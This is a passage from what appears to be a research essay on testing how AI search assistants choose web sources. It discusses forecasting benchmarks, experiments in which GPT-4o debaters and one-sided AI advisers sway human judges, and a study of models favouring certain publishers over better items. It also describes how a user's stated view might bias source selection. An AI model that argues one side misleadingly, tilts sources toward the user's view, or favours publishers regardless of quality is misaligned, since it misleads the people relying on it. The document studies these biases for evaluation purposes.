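| Exa | 0.213 | 64.6% |
| Parallel | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| Market price, for comparison | 0.176 | 71.9% |

The score varied by up to 0.043 between search services, and by up to 0.027 between four models from different companies that all used Tavily's results. Serper, which returns Google's ranked results, is the closest of the four services to an ordinary-search baseline, and it did significantly worse than Tavily.

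The pages themselves may not explain the whole difference. Tavily and Parallel select page content or excerpts to suit the query, and the services received different follow-up queries. The other three services scored within 0.006 of one another, although four in five of the pages in the pooled results were each returned by only one service.

The choice of sources seems to have mattered more than careful reading. Tao and colleagues examined the 111 cases in which the models did much worse than the market. A model given the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information missing from the search results as to misreading.

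*FutureSim* (2026) had GPT-5.5 forecast events either after searching repeatedly, which is closer to what an assistant does, or after a single query the day before the outcome, which is closer to an ordinary search. Repeated searching did better. The single query produced forecasts so overconfident that they scored well below zero on a scale where a simple reference forecast scores zero. In one comparison, the model's accuracy rose a lot but its probability score didn't improve, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the problem.

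Wang and colleagues found smaller differences between sources. Their test, FABench, ran each of eight models with no sources, with the news archive, with web search screened for later information, and with both. They rescaled the Brier score so that always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Having both sources raised the average score by 3.4 points over having none. All eight models scored slightly higher with web search than with the archive, but none did significantly better with both than with either one. Each model ran its own searches, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the source.

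Choosing sources well helps less when the published sources share the same error. In one FABench question, box-office forecasts had all overestimated a film's opening, and the models' searches returned those forecasts. An assistant that reported this evidence faithfully would have misled the reader. One such case is weak evidence of the assistant's judgement, so the test needs many questions.

Both teams also hid market prices from the models. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by citing a page that shows the current odds, which the reader would only have to copy.

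The main weakness is that these questions are about events. More than half of the cases in ForecastGym concerned standard sports bets, such as who would win a match, and few websites have a reason to mislead people about that. Testers could write questions closer to the dispute, such as whether restaurant employment in a particular state will fall in the year after its minimum wage rises. But the outcome wouldn't settle the dispute, since many other things affect restaurant employment.

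### Known facts inside polarised topics

People still argue about masks, but researchers can check whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Questions like this have known answers, but unlike questions about ice on burns, they also involve political loyalties and misleading web pages. Two experiments have measured how people and models judge difficult factual claims when AI systems argue about them.

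*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 whose answers experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge marked a claim true or false, took part in three rounds of discussion and then answered again. The discussion was either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for a single side, which was correct about half the time. GPT-4o could cite both factual and misleading web pages.

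In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing each side. They had about half the judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, and collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. They also tested AI judges, including the three below, which started with no assigned belief.

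| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: all people | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman: mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman: sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro: people | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro: GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Carro: Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
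| Carro: Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

In both experiments, people became more accurate after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. In the COVID-19 experiment, the Brier score for their confidence also improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. Of the people who began with the right answer and heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end. The previous section's calculation gives a reason to expect this kind of harm from one-sided sources.

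The debate figures may be slightly too high, because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first and then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Among sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was also small enough to be due to chance.

The results for AI judges are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy after debates when it imitated a particular participant, compared with 69.8% without a persona. These are final scores, so they may partly reflect what GPT-4o already knew. In their tests on climate claims, a single adviser arguing for the wrong side sharply reduced the accuracy of both GPT-4o and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while debates had a steadier effect.

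Carro and colleagues found that the change in accuracy after the debates depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mistaken belief to start with, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% under the same conditions.

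On questions with persuasive pages on both sides, a small model used as a reader may do worse even when the sources are fair, and testers could wrongly blame the assistant. A strong model may already know the facts. Neither can replace people on polarised topics, so testers need human readers from both sides of the argument.

Neither study tested source selection, however. The researchers assigned the sides, so every debate contained both positions, and the systems argued directly with the judge. An assistant decides which positions to include, and the pages it selects don't respond to each other's arguments. The topics in the second study were obscure rather than polarised, so it shows more about how people correct mistakes than about how they give up political beliefs.

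To adapt this approach, testers could collect both source sets for each claim and measure the accuracy gain. Half the correct answers should suit one side of the wider argument and half the other. If the assistant gains 9 points on the first half and loses 1 point on the second, the average gain of 4 points hides a possible lean. However, the assistant probably knows many of these facts already. An assistant that reports unwelcome facts fairly could still choose one-sided pages when the facts are unclear.

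### Plotting the gain against past dispute

Testers can also group settled questions by how disputed each one used to be, measure the accuracy gain in each group, and check whether it shrinks as dispute increases. To measure past dispute, they can use a third search system to collect a large set of pages from before the question was settled, then calculate the share that took the less common side. For forecasts, a prediction market price near 50% indicates high dispute.

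Here is an invented result with the same number of questions in each group:

| Past dispute | Pages on the less common side | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10% | 8 points |
| Medium | 10% to 30% | 5 points |
| High | Over 30% | 1 point |

The average gain is 4.7 points, but nearly all of it comes from questions on which most pages already agreed. A careful selector should help at least as much when pages conflict, because there is more to sort out. A gain that shrinks from 8 points to 1 fits a system that mostly leaves out minority views or finds support for answers it remembers. A straight line through the three results would predict a loss of about 2 points at the next level of disagreement, where open disputes might lie. That estimate is rough, but the trend is evidence against carry-over, whereas steady gains of, say, 6, 5 and 6 points would be evidence for it.

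Detecting such a trend takes many questions. If the 400 questions in the earlier example were split evenly into three groups, and the reader's result changed on a fifth of the questions, the 7-point drop from low to high dispute would have a 95% interval of about −4 to 18 points. With 400 questions in each group, the interval would be about 1 to 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point drop, a test would need about 630 questions in each group, and few topics have that many well-documented former disputes.

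The gain may also shrink because early evidence on a disputed question is too thin for any choice of pages to help. Testers can check this by running a second search method on the same questions. If that method still beats the baseline by 6 points on highly disputed questions, better pages were available and the assistant didn't choose them.

Forecasting results offer limited evidence that sources help less where opinion is divided. With both kinds of source, the accuracy of the models in FABench rose by about 4 to 6 points on technology, health and culture. On geopolitics it rose little or fell, with Kimi K3 losing 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the geopolitical coverage consisted largely of commentary and competing predictions. In ForecastGym, the models slightly beat the market when the evidence pointed towards the outcome, and fell behind only when it was mixed or misleading.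 Neither study grouped its questions by how much people disagreed about them, and some FABench topics had as few as 13 questions.

### Checks that need no answer key

Testers can detect some kinds of bias on the contested questions themselves, for example by reversing the user's stated view. They ask whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, once as someone who believes it does and once as someone who believes it doesn't, and compare the sources the assistant chooses. They also need to repeat a neutral version of the question to measure how much the sources vary from run to run. If the sources overlap by 66% between neutral runs but by 40% between runs with opposite views, the user's view is probably affecting the selection. Counting the sources on each side then shows whether the assistant favours those that agree with the user. This check wouldn't detect bias in an assistant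 that favours the same side whatever the user believes.

Testers can also check whether the chosen sources cover the main positions on a question. Before collecting any sources, they list the positions that informed people hold, perhaps from a survey of economists. People who don't know which system chose the pages then record the position each page takes. The result depends heavily on the list, since whoever writes it decides which views count. A position that deserves a strong source can also count as covered by a single weak page. And requiring every position to appear would reward an assistant for including sources for a claim that the evidence has nearly ruled out.

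The remaining check is whether judges who can't see the publisher choose the same pages. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how publishers' names affect the choices of 12 AI models. The models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and selected from up to ten results at a time. To separate a preference for a website from a preference for better items, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list.

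Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, while only two preferred Target. These preferences could outweigh quality. In pairs where one item met one requirement fewer than the other, models that chose only one item picked the worse one 68% of the time when it came from a site they preferred and the better one came from a site they tended to avoid, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Both figures are medians across models and types of search.

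Hiding web addresses and site names weakened the preference but didn't remove it, perhaps because the items differed in other ways. The researchers then swapped the names on pairs of items and left the text unchanged. In the academic searches, models chose the same paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred site's name. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points.

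Song and colleagues also tested how such preferences might arise. They trained three small models on choices in which an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when a rival's was equally good. An assistant could learn to favour a newspaper or journal in the same way.

Missing information made the preference stronger. When the researchers added the same price to two product descriptions that had lacked one, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop less often. But telling the models that a web address has no bearing on price made almost no difference. Testers should therefore remove publishers' names from the pages instead of asking judges to ignore them.

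For a question about the minimum wage, testers could take all the pages an assistant opened, delete the publishers' names and web addresses, and ask judges to choose the best five. A second group would choose with the names visible. If the second group's choices are much closer to the assistant's, the names may have influenced the assistant too. Such influence isn't necessarily bias, because a publisher's record is useful evidence about a page. Judges may recognize a publisher from its style even without the name. Song and colleagues didn't study political questions, on which the names may matter more or less.

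An assistant could pass all three checks and still choose bad sources. For example, it could draw five pages at random from a large pool split evenly between two positions. The user's view and the publishers' names wouldn't affect the draw, and both positions would appear in about 94% of draws. The assistant would look consistent and balanced without assessing any of the evidence. If the pages on one side rested on a faulty study, it would cite them as readily as the others.
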